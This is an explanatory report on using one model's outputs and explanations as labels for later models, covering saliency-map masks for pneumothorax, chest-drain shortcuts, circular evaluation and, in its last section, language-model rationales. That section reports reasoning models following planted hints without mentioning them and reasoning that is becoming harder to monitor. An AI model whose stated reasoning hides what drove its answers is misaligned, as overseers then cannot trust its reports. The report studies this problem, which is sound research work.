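# Risks of using a model's own explanations to train and test later models

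## How one model's output becomes the next model's training data

Machine-learning models learn from labelled examples, and another model can supply the labels. A developer can run an existing model (the source model) on unlabelled data and use its output to train or test a new one (the successor model). That output may be the source model's answers or its explanations, which are accounts of what drove those answers, such as a heat map over an image or a few sentences of stated reasons. If an explanation is wrong or incomplete, the successor can learn the mistake, and a test that uses the same labels will not reveal it. Most measurements of this problem come from radiology, where researchers have long compared several doctors' readings of the same image.

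Viniavskyi, Dobko and Dobosevych (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Segmentation for Disease Localization in Chest X-Ray Images*, built such a chain for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. They began with a classifier, a network that labels a whole X-ray as showing pneumothorax or not. From the classifier they computed saliency maps, heat maps of the regions that most influenced its output. They kept the regions above a threshold, adjusted the outlines to follow visible shapes, and used another network to sharpen the borders. This produced a mask for each image, which marks every pixel as abnormal or not. They then trained a segmentation network, a model that draws masks, on these masks instead of outlines drawn by doctors.

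Developers train models on other models' output to save expert time. Viniavskyi and colleagues cite an estimate that drawing a box around an object is about 15 times faster than tracing its mask, and a yes-or-no label is quicker still. *A public generalizable AI tool for automated segmentation* reports that annotators needed about three and a half minutes per slice to label photographs of brain slices, and some 215 hours for the 1,414 training images. Text labels can be very cheap. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat label radiology reports for about $0.018 each, which was cheaper than a human expert at any wage above $0.64 to $1.50 an hour. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, researchers rarely report labelling time per image and almost never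 report the cost of labelling a whole dataset.

### What drove the output, and what is true

A saliency map and a mask can look identical, but the map is evidence of which pixels drove the classifier's output, while the mask is meant to show where the air is in the patient. A label is the answer attached to an example (1 for pneumothorax, 0 for none), and training treats it as true. Converting the map into a mask and using it as a label therefore treats the pixels that drove the classifier's output as the location of the air, and nothing in the procedure checks whether that is justified.

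*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can fail, using a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the classifier's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then recorded whether each pneumothorax in the test set had a drain, and 80% did. The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random pneumothorax image above a random image without a pneumothorax (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Detecting the second group matters more because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

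If such a classifier relied on the chest drain to detect pneumothorax, a saliency map highlighting the drain would correctly show what the classifier used but not where the trapped air was. A mask made from that map would train the next model to label the drain as trapped air. Viniavskyi and colleagues used X-rays from the same ChestX-ray14 collection, so their masks could have contained this error, but they did not count how many of their maps highlighted drains.

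*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have both properties and still be wrong about the patient. In practice, the two are easy to confuse. Clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, gave them an average plausibility of 4.39 out of 5, and saw attention to artefacts in 9% of them. This review measured plausibility, not faithfulness. All 100 maps also came from correctly classified images, and maps from misclassified images would probably look odder.

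Written explanations have the same weakness, and it may be worse because prose is persuasive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that an explanation can be fluent and convincing and still miss the computations that influenced the output. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, and their conclusions vary with the task and the model. A developer who trains on such text is trusting that the explanation describes both the source model and the world accurately.

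### Three routes from source to successor

The pneumothorax chain used the most direct route, in which the source model's output becomes the successor's training labels, called pseudo-labels. Such a chain can start before the source model. In similar work, *CheXseg* (Gadgil, Endo and colleagues, 2021), the source classifier had learned from labels that a program extracted from written radiology reports.

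A developer can have one language model write answers or explanations, then train another on that text. Weng and colleagues used answers. They had three large models mark the phrases in radiology reports that deny a finding, such as "no evidence of dissection", and trained smaller models on those marks. Small models trained on human labels did better. The gap in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses, was about 0.042 with little training data and 0.022 with more. Using a better large model to mark the phrases made almost no difference to how well the smaller models did.

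A more cautious developer treats the source model's output as a draft for experts to correct. Drafts do not always make labelling quick. For *Hepatic Vessel Map (HVM)*, a set of liver CT scans, a junior radiologist spent an average of 1.5 hours per case correcting AI-generated masks, and a senior colleague spent another half hour on review. The time saved was clearer for ultrasound scans of ovaries. In *An artificial intelligence platform for automated measurement and count estimation*, experts took 220 seconds per ovary by hand and worked about 2.2 times faster from AI drafts, including processing time. Drafting works for text too. For *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) extracted data from 46 studies with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They then checked each study's most important entry,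 the source of its correct answers, against sentences copied from the study.

In the remaining route, the source model supplies some or all of the answers used to test its successor. This can happen almost unnoticed. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether MedCLIP, a newer model trained on X-rays and medical text, also relies on chest drains. This required knowing which test images contained a drain. People had marked drains only on images with pneumothorax, so for the other images the team used labels from a network trained on those marks. The team inspected five images by eye, and three that were labelled "no drain" plainly had one. Those five were picked because they were odd, so they can't give an error rate. There is still good reason to suspect the labels, because the network learned from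 patients with pneumothorax and then labelled patients without it.

*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes the same step with even less human involvement. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs its own programs, built a drain detector from the same human marks. The detector reached 97.1% accuracy on held-out images from the annotated set. The study then used its unverified output as drain labels for ChestX-ray14 and every outside dataset. But according to Pedersen and colleagues, the annotated set contains only pneumothorax cases, so the 97.1% is weak evidence of the detector's accuracy on patients without pneumothorax.

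In language-model work, this route usually involves an AI grader. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score other models' written explanations on six aspects, including clarity. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives an AI model chest X-rays with an overlay showing where one learned feature responds most strongly. The AI model must decide whether the marked structure is a spurious cue, such as a drain, that a pneumothorax classifier could exploit, so its judgement determines whether another model's evidence counts as sound.

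### Measuring a model against a reference

Any evaluation compares a model's output with an answer the evaluator treats as correct. The reporting guideline *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) calls this answer the reference standard and advises against the older term "ground truth" because the label may be uncertain. *Deep learning workflow in radiology* lists tissue samples, follow-up examinations, a different kind of scan and the patient's later outcome as possible sources. Very often the source is one or more readers, the people (usually radiologists) who interpret the images. If two of three readers see a pneumothorax and the majority decides, the reference standard records a 1 and leaves out the third reader's doubt.

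Five measures recur in this literature. The sensitivity and specificity examples use a case from Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, in which 200 of 1,000 people are ill. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) explains that Dice and IoU (intersection over union) both run from 0 to 1. The kappa example comes from Alkhattab and Bokhary, who report that two specialists reading 1,717 dental X-rays disagreed on 22% of teeth, with a kappa of 0.56. Those last two numbers imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the teeth.

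| Measure | Definition | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of ill people whom the test flags | 160 of 200 flagged: 0.80 |
| Specificity | Share of healthy people whom the test clears | 700 of 800 cleared: 0.875 |
| Dice | Twice the shared area, divided by the sum of the two mask areas | Two 100-pixel masks share 50 pixels: 100/200 = 0.50 |
| IoU | Shared area, divided by the area that either mask covers | Same masks: 50/150 = 0.33 |
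| Kappa | Agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance | (0.78 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.56 |

In the pneumothorax chain, Viniavskyi and colleagues measured an IoU of 0.142 between the dataset's own masks and the masks cut from saliency maps, on test images that did show a pneumothorax. Sharpening the borders raised it to 0.154, and the successor model reached 0.162, so the shared area was still only about a sixth of the combined area. Over all test images the figure was 0.77, presumably because an empty mask on a healthy lung counts as a perfect match. Read alone, that figure would make the method look far better than it was.

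### Random and systematic error

How much harm bad labels do depends on the kind of error. *Imperfect Segmentation Labels* (2018) defines an error as biased, or systematic, if the labeller would repeat it when labelling the same image again. A slip caused by a shaking hand is random. If half of all masks put a tumour's edge two pixels too far left and half put it two pixels too far right, the average edge is correct, and a model fitted to many masks can recover it. If every mask puts the edge five pixels too far left, the average edge is also five pixels too far left, and more data will not help.

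Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, tested random and systematic label errors on brain-tumour scans. They warped the training masks at random, and even unrealistically large distortions lowered the Dice score by only 4% to 6%. Shifting every mask by the same five pixels lowered it by about 10%. The difference was not always this large. Removing the left half of every tumour mask, which is also a highly systematic error, lowered the score by only 5% to 8%.

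In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) trained a model on heart ultrasound images and replaced suspect masks with the model's current predictions. In one experiment, the faulty masks merged the heart muscle with the chamber it surrounds and had a Dice score of 0.74 against the original masks. The replacements scored 0.94 when one mask in eight had this fault, but 0.77 when half did. The likely reason is that a model trained on mostly correct masks still learns to predict correct ones, while a model that has learned the fault reproduces it in the replacements. Islam and colleagues also found ordinary training surprisingly robust to annotation errors, and they put the usual rate of such errors below 10%.

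That reassurance concerns human annotators, though. A trained network normally produces the same output each time it receives the same image, so its mistakes are systematic almost by definition. If a classifier relies on drains, its maps will be wrong in the same way across treated patients, which could put the share of faulty masks well above 10%.

### Circularity and amplification

Both teams could measure the damage because they corrupted the training labels and left the test labels alone. If the test labels have the same fault, the test is circular. Suppose 100 patients have pneumothorax, 80 of them have been treated with a drain, and a source model flags exactly those 80. If its output is used as the test labels, a successor that flags the same 80 has a measured sensitivity of 1.0. Its real sensitivity is 0.80, because it has missed all 20 untreated patients. A larger test set labeled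 in the same way would give the same perfect score.

A milder form arises when the model and the readers only rely on the same poor image. Alkhattab and Bokhary compare two evaluations of one commercial family of dental AI. Its sensitivity was 92.3% when readers of the same X-rays supplied the reference answers, and 47.9% when specialists supplied them from three-dimensional scans they read blind. The two evaluations also differed in size, patients and design, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the reference standard.

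Amplification is a training fault in which errors grow as each model's mistakes enter the next model's labels. Errors don't always grow; in the pneumothorax chain, the overlap rose slightly at every step. But they can grow quickly. For example, three models might be trained in a row, each labeling the data for the next and each finding 90% of the cases marked in its own training labels and nothing else. Out of 100 real cases, the first would find 90, the second 81 and the third 73. Each would still have a sensitivity of 0.90 when scored against the labels it learned from.

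## Turning heat maps into training masks

Viniavskyi and colleagues made their pneumothorax masks by weakly supervised segmentation, in which people label whole images and a model produces the masks. *FMaMIL* (2025) presents one such method for medical images and describes image-level labels as the mainstream choice in medicine because they are the easiest for clinics to obtain. Errors can enter when a developer trains the classifier, computes the heat map, applies a threshold to it or refines the resulting borders, and the successor model then learns those errors from the finished masks.

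### From image label to mask

The classifier is usually a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that show how strongly one pattern appears in each part of the image. In the simplest design, the network averages each grid, multiplies the average by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for pneumothorax. A class activation map (CAM) multiplies every cell by its grid's weight without averaging first, then adds the grids together to show how much each part of the image contributes to the score.

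Grad-CAM also works for networks that lack the averaging step. It takes its weights from gradients, which measure how much the score would change if the value in one cell rose slightly. Gadgil and colleagues used it to build CheXseg, and their description comes down to two formulas. Here y is the score for one finding, Aₖ is feature map k, and Z is the number of cells in it:

Weight of feature map k: αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all cells (i, j)

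Heat at cell (i, j): L(i, j) = ReLU(Σ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j)), summed over all feature maps k

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map keeps only the evidence in favour of the finding. In a network that averages its grids, every gradient equals the learned weight divided by Z. Grad-CAM then produces the class activation map, except for a constant factor and the negative values replaced with zero.

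An invented example shows the arithmetic. The grid has 3 × 3 cells, the size Gadgil and colleagues give for ResNets, a common family of networks. Trapped air lies in the top-middle, top-right and middle-right cells. A chest drain crosses the middle-right and bottom-right cells. The network has three feature maps and has learned to give tubes a large weight.

| Row of the grid | Tube pattern (weight 0.8) | Lung-edge pattern (weight 0.2) | Normal-lung pattern (weight −0.2) | Grad-CAM |
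|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 5 | 5, 0, 0 | 0, 0.6, 1.0 |
| Middle | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 2 | 5, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 3.6 |
| Bottom | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 4.0 |

The middle-right cell, for instance, gets 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6. Cutting the map at 2.0, half its highest value, keeps the middle-right and bottom-right cells. Only one of them contains air, and the two cells and the true region together cover four cells, so the IoU is 1/4 = 0.25. A cut at 0.5 keeps all four warm cells and raises the IoU to 0.75. No cut can remove the drain and keep the air, because the hottest cell on the map contains only the drain.

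Researchers choose the cutoff in different ways. Gadgil and colleagues picked the value that gave the highest mean IoU for each finding on training images, which requires some existing masks for comparison. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations of Classifiers Enhance Medical Image Segmentation via End-to-end Pre-training*, cut at the 80th percentile, which keeps the hottest fifth of the pixels. If that rule applies to each image separately, every mask has the same size, however small the disease. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, give an average pneumothorax size of 1.3%, presumably of the image area. For a pneumothorax of that size, a mask covering 20% of the image could reach an IoU of at most 1.3/20 = 0.065, even if it contained the whole pneumothorax. Chen, Li and colleagues found that tighter masks improved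 results for lung regions but worsened them for the heart, the collarbones and medical devices.

To refine the borders, Gadgil and colleagues tried the Inter-pixel Relation Network (IRNet), which Viniavskyi and colleagues had used. IRNet learns from the heat map itself, treating pixels above 0.3 as part of the object and pixels below 0.05 as background. It estimates the object's centre and edges, then spreads high values to neighbouring pixels until they meet an edge. This can repair a fuzzy outline but can't move a mask off the wrong object, because IRNet learns the object's location from the heat map.

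Other refinement tools have the same limit. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization* (2025) discusses conditional random fields, which align a mask with visible edges, and SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model. Both can extend a mask that covers too little, but they work poorly when the map highlights the wrong pixels. In the invented example, refinement would probably outline the drain sharply. In CheXseg, when heat maps were the only source of masks, IRNet raised the successor's mean IoU over ten findings from 0.142 to 0.156 but lowered its IoU for pneumothorax from 0.057 to 0.024.

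### Coarse and partial maps

Even a map centred on the right place has little detail. A typical Grad-CAM grid has 14 × 14 cells, while a chest X-ray is usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers about 143 × 143 pixels. Software enlarges and smooths the grid to fit the image, which makes it look finer without adding information. A pneumothorax, often a thin rim of air along the lung, can be narrower than one cell.

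One study compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. Two radiologists traced ten kinds of finding on the test images to provide the reference, and three others traced the same findings as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its mean IoU was 24% below that of the three radiologists. Its hit rate, a more lenient measure that only requires the hottest pixel to fall inside the traced region, was 29% below theirs. The gap was largest for small and elongated findings, with an IoU 76% lower for lung lesions.

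Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the three radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). These have vague borders, so the result may be due more to the difficulty of tracing them than to the quality of the maps. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' on any finding.

The classifier recognised support devices, a category that includes chest drains, with an AUC of 0.97, yet the map's hottest pixel fell on a device in only 36% of cases. Either the network used something else in the image, or the map misrepresented what the network used. Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines can't show which explanation is correct. The mask is wrong either way, but the answer determines whether to replace the classifier or the saliency method.

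Training also does not reward a classifier for responding to a whole lesion when one bright corner is enough to get the label right. If the network uses only that corner, a faithful map marks only the corner. The review *Emerging Trends in Pseudo-Label Refinement for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2025) still lists such partial coverage among the main faults of masks made from class activation maps. *Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging* (2026) describes the same problem in brain scans and adds that repeated refinement can suppress rare parts of lesions.

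Newer methods can do much better. In *Hide-and-Seek Attribution*, Atad, Marka and colleagues (2025) used CT scans to outline cancer that had spread to the spine, without training on any lesion masks. They trained an image generator on slices from 5,644 vertebrae and a classifier on 565 vertebrae labelled healthy or malignant. The generator redraws a diseased vertebra as a healthy one, and the places where the two pictures differ become candidate lesions. The method then restores one candidate at a time, keeping the others hidden, and the classifier scores the picture again. If the probability of cancer is 0.9 for the original, 0.1 for the healthy version and 0.7 with one candidate restored, that candidate accounts for (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75 of the evidence. The method keeps candidates that reach 0.5.

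They scored the masks against one radiologist's outlines. The Dice scores below cover only lesions that overlapped between the two.

| Source of the mask | Dice, lesions that add bone | Dice, lesions that destroy bone |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Simple brightness threshold | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Hide-and-Seek Attribution | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Second radiologist | 0.81 | 0.51 |

The brightness threshold, which uses no trained model, beat Grad-CAM by a wide margin. That is a poor result for the standard tool, at least where a lesion differs from its surroundings mainly in brightness. The new method was tested on 94 vertebrae from 17 patients, all with cancer, so the test could not show how often it marks healthy bone. Its advantage was not statistically significant in vertebrae with both kinds of lesion.

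A more basic limit is that the method assumes irrelevant differences between the two pictures will not raise the classifier's score. But a shortcut would raise it, because the classifier has learned to treat the shortcut as evidence of disease. Restoring candidates one at a time can therefore filter out accidental marks, but not cues the classifier has wrongly learned to rely on.

### Testing whether a map depends on the model

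A mask made from a saliency map can carry information about the disease only if the map reflects what the classifier learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the model-parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps. In the data test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those from a normally trained network. The networks trained on shuffled labels fitted over 95% of their training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

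Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods hardly changed when the model's weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without training. This failure can mislead people making masks, because a map that traces the edges of an image can look more precise than one that depends on the diagnosis.

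Integrated Gradients, which Chen and colleagues used for their masks, had a mixed result. It adds up gradients as the image fades in from black. After randomisation, the signs of its values changed, so evidence for a class could become evidence against it. But the absolute values still showed the outline of the object, and Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one. Masks made from absolute values would be especially prone to this problem.

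Passing the tests is a minimum requirement, because they only show whether a saliency method's maps depend on the model. If a classifier relies on drains, its Grad-CAM map will mark drains, and the marks will change when the weights are randomized, so the map will pass even if the classifier ignores the disease.

Human inspection may not catch it either. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave people with machine-learning experience two models that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One had learned from mislabelled photos and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. Participants judged which model was more likely to classify a given image correctly, and were right 68% of the time without maps and 67% with Grad-CAM maps. Even artificial maps designed to reveal the answer raised this only to 76%, which was not a significant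 improvement. The study was too small to rule out modest benefits, but it gives little reason to expect people to spot a classifier trained on faulty labels by glancing through heat maps.

### Shortcuts turned into masks

Chest drains are the best-documented example of how a shortcut can lead to a bad mask, although different research groups have measured different parts of the process. The shortcut can be very strong. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a standard classifier on CheXpert images in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and most of the others did not. On test images where all the pneumothorax cases and none of the others had drains, the AUC was 0.995. When the pattern was reversed, it fell to 0.226. This means that, given one patient with an untreated pneumothorax and one with a drain but no pneumothorax, the classifier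 scored the wrong patient higher about 77% of the time.

Kina and Petersen then raised the AUC to 0.73 on both kinds of test image by adjusting the scores separately for images with and without drains. The network had therefore also learned useful signs of pneumothorax, but the drain had outweighed them in the final score. Grad-CAM takes its weights from the gradients of that score, so a map from the unadjusted network would presumably still centre on drains. The test had only 100 images, and the drain labels came from another classifier with an AUC of 0.84, although they kept only its most confident predictions.

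They also built the training set to encourage the shortcut, and ordinary training produces smaller gaps. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found an AUC of 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on those without. Pedersen and colleagues found hardly any gap in classifiers built on MedCLIP, which scored 0.840 for pneumothorax with drains and 0.812 without. However, a model produced their drain labels, and errors in those labels may have obscured the difference. Some of this variation must come from the data and some from the model, so a developer can't assume that a source model either has or lacks the shortcut.

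Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, found signs of the shortcut in a model's heat maps. They trained a transformer, a network that weighs relations between patches of an image, on four public X-ray collections and explained its output with Grad-CAM and with a method based on the network's own attention weights. On some images, both kinds of map marked a chest tube instead of the pneumothorax. The team also measured the share of each map's hot area inside the true region, averaged over many thresholds. On SIIM-ACR, a set of X-rays with pneumothorax masks, the share was 0.11 for Grad-CAM and 0.16 for the attention-based maps. The maps' coarse resolution partly explains these low values. The team did not count how many maps marked a tube.

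These maps worked as explanations. Radiologists in the study reported that the maps helped them notice the model's focus on chest tubes, and a radiologist who sees a heat map centred on a tube can reject the diagnosis. A segmentation network trained on the same map would learn to label the tube as disease.

The next step is turning the map into a mask, and a well-known example comes from ordinary photographs. *Railroad is not a Train* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes classifiers whose maps for "train" spill onto the rails. Trains and rails nearly always appear together, so a label for the whole photo does little to teach the network to separate them. Sharpening the borders does not help, because the rails have clear borders too. Adding a separate model that distinguishes prominent objects from the background raised the masks' score on a measure of border accuracy from 27.5% to 65.9%.

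But the extra model made systematic errors of its own, such as overlooking small people beside a train, and Lee and colleagues had to add a rule to stop the new classifier from learning them. The remedy would also probably help less with drains, because a drain is a distinct foreground object, whereas rails are part of a photo's background.

*Learning to Detour* (2024) gives more direct evidence that the problem comes from the classifier. The method mixed the features of objects with the backgrounds of other photos during training, which made the backgrounds less useful as cues. Both the masks made from the classifier and the segmentation results improved.

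Whether the successor then outlines drains depends on what its training masks mark. Li and colleagues tested eight large pre-trained image models on SIIM-ACR, where 74% of the X-rays with pneumothorax showed a chest drain, compared with 11% of the others. With their pre-trained parts frozen, the models classified pneumothorax with AUCs of up to 0.964, but their best Dice score for outlining it was only 0.433, compared with 0.478 for a network trained for the task from scratch. The frozen models scored at least 0.890 for outlining the heart, but an automatic method produced the heart masks, so that figure measures agreement with another model. Li and colleagues concluded that the models used drains to classify pneumothorax and that this strategy fails for outlining it.

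A model that outlines the drain fails against the SIIM-ACR masks because they mark the air. Masks from a drain-reliant classifier would reward it for outlining the drain. Neither Wollek and colleagues nor Li and colleagues trained a successor on such masks, so for X-rays this last step remains an inference, though a strong one. The error would also be hard to detect from the usual scores. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) points out that a segmentation network can outline a coherent object but give it the wrong name, and that overlap scores don't distinguish this mistake from a badly drawn outline. Outlining a drain cleanly but labelling it as trapped air would be such a mistake.

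### Expert masks as an anchor

Flawed masks can still be useful if a developer combines them with good ones, as CheXseg shows most clearly. Gadgil and colleagues trained a classifier on CheXpert, turned its Grad-CAM maps into masks and mixed 100 of these with 150 masks drawn by radiologists. They varied the chance that each training example carried a radiologist's mask, and tested every version on 500 other X-rays that radiologists had annotated, so the test was independent of the heat maps.

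The best mix drew 90% of its training examples from the radiologists' masks and reached a mean IoU of 0.270 over ten findings. The paper reports this as a 9.7% improvement over radiologists' masks alone (0.246) and a 73.1% improvement over heat maps alone (0.156 at best). The mix also matched or exceeded the agreement among radiologists on three of the ten findings: atelectasis, airspace opacity and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). It closed 57.2% of the gap between the heat-map version and the radiologists, which implies a mean IoU of about 0.36 for the radiologists.

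The 9.7% gain is only 0.024 in absolute terms, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two results (0.261 to 0.279 and 0.228 to 0.264) overlap slightly. Most of the gain came from pneumothorax, pleural effusion and edema (fluid in the lung tissue). For pneumothorax, the IoU rose from 0.017 to 0.077, a large relative improvement, but the outlines were still almost useless. For enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widening of the central chest), radiologists' masks alone did slightly better than the mix.

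CheXseg also shows that adding more heat maps helps little without radiologists' masks. Increasing their number from 100 to 20,000 raised the mean IoU from 0.129 to 0.142 with plain Grad-CAM, and from 0.125 to 0.156 with refined borders. Just 150 masks from radiologists did far better than either. We would expect these results if most of the errors in the heat maps are systematic.

Chen and colleagues make a better case for using heat maps in large numbers, because they use them only for pre-training. They trained 17 classifiers on 191,027 CheXpert images and combined their heat maps into 14 masks for each X-ray, giving more weight to the classifiers that were more accurate on each finding. They pre-trained a segmentation network on these masks, then fine-tuned part of it on ordinary reference masks of lungs, hearts, collarbones and areas of COVID-19 infection. For infection, the IoU was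 0.775, compared with 0.727 for a similar network pre-trained only to classify CheXpert images. With a newer type of network, it was 0.921 compared with 0.837. For lungs, which are large and easy to outline, the gains over the best alternative were smaller, at 0.35 percentage points with the first network and 1.45 with the newer one.

To deal with inaccurate explanations, Chen and colleagues suggest using more and better classifiers and tuning the thresholds, and they point to their good results. They did not insert wrong masks to test how much fine-tuning could correct. Combining 17 classifiers should cancel errors that differ between them, but all 17 learned from the same labels, so a shared shortcut could remain. None of the tasks they tested involved pneumothorax, where the drain shortcut would matter most.

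Another option is to use expert masks to correct the heat maps directly. *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models* (Yu, Franzen and colleagues, 2024) treats the computation of a heat map as part of the network and trains it to match human-drawn masks of objects in photos. When few masks were available, with as few as one image per class, this beat comparable standard segmentation networks by up to 10 percentage points of mean IoU. The masks are used to correct the heat map during training, so it is no longer an unchecked source of labels.

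Expert marks can also reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut before anyone computes a heat map. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* compared several classifiers on 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, 760 of whom had a pneumothorax. Existing classifiers trained only on public image labels reached an AUC of at most 0.778, and chest tubes biased them so strongly that they could not tell sick from healthy patients in some subgroups. A newer classifier, trained on fewer images with experts' marks showing where the lung's lining had come away from the chest wall, reached 0.877 and had much less of this bias. It also differed in its design and data sources, so the marks may not explain all of the improvement.

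Human-drawn masks do not remove every shortcut, however. Lin, Weng and colleagues showed in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) that segmentation networks can learn to rely on the measurement marks, or calipers, that clinicians leave on scans. Such marks can remain in the image even when an expert has drawn every mask correctly.

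## Training language models on explanations of their own behaviour

A developer can train a later model on a language model's written explanations of its answers. How much error comes with those explanations depends on how the developer chose them. A developer might keep an explanation because it reads well or because it ends in the right answer. The developers of the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a method from 2022, had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, trained it on the reasoning that ended correctly, and repeated the cycle. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the answer, had it write reasoning that led there, and trained it on that text as if it had worked without help.

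This filter does not check the reasoning. A model can reach the right answer through a shortcut and write a plausible argument for it, and that argument will enter the training set. In the chest drain example, the heat map accurately showed what the model relied on but was a false label for the disease. A rationale can have the opposite problem, giving a sound argument that does not describe how the model reached its answer.

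Developers can instead build the explanation by experiment. They ask the model a question that contains a cue, such as a hint that the answer is A, then remove the cue and ask again. If the answer changes to B, they record as the training label that removing the hint would change the answer to B. Nobody has to judge whether this counterfactual explanation sounds convincing.

Such a label is accurate but narrow, because it covers only the cue that the developer thought to remove. It can also miss a cue that matters. Suppose a question contains two hints that point to A. The model would answer B without any hints, but either hint is enough to make it answer A. Removing either hint alone doesn't change the answer, so both labels record no effect.

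### What models report without training

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues slipped hints into multiple-choice questions and found that reasoning models could follow a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) directly asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether removing the hint would change its answer. They balanced the test so that the answer would change in about half the cases, but the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. It correctly named the answer it would give without the hint 96.4% of the time when the hint made no difference, but only 10.3% of the time when the hint did.

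How a small model answers an unfamiliar kind of question is weak evidence about the best systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, reports that models can contradict themselves when someone rephrases a question about their reasoning. It also cites evidence that explanations may become more faithful when a model cannot do the task without reasoning.

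But more capable models may need to write down less of their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that problems are harder to catch by reading GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A developer who collects rationales from the newest models may therefore get better arguments but a less complete record of what produced the answers.

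### Training a model to predict its own answers

Li and colleagues tried to fix poor self-reports by training models to predict the results of experiments. In these experiments they removed hints, and they also changed activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. While a model processed "Paris is the capital of", for example, they replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether the output changed from France to Italy. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted both whether the answer would change and what it would be.

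| Model predicting the behaviour of Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing a hint | Effect of replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

When trained to predict Qwen3-8B's behaviour, Qwen3-8B itself did better than Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size. Li and colleagues attribute this to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals when it explains itself. Closely related models seem to share much of this advantage. In another task, models described which kinds of text activate a given internal feature of Llama-3.1-8B. Two sibling models of the same size scored about 77 out of 100, similar to Llama-3.1-8B's own score of 76. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74 at best.

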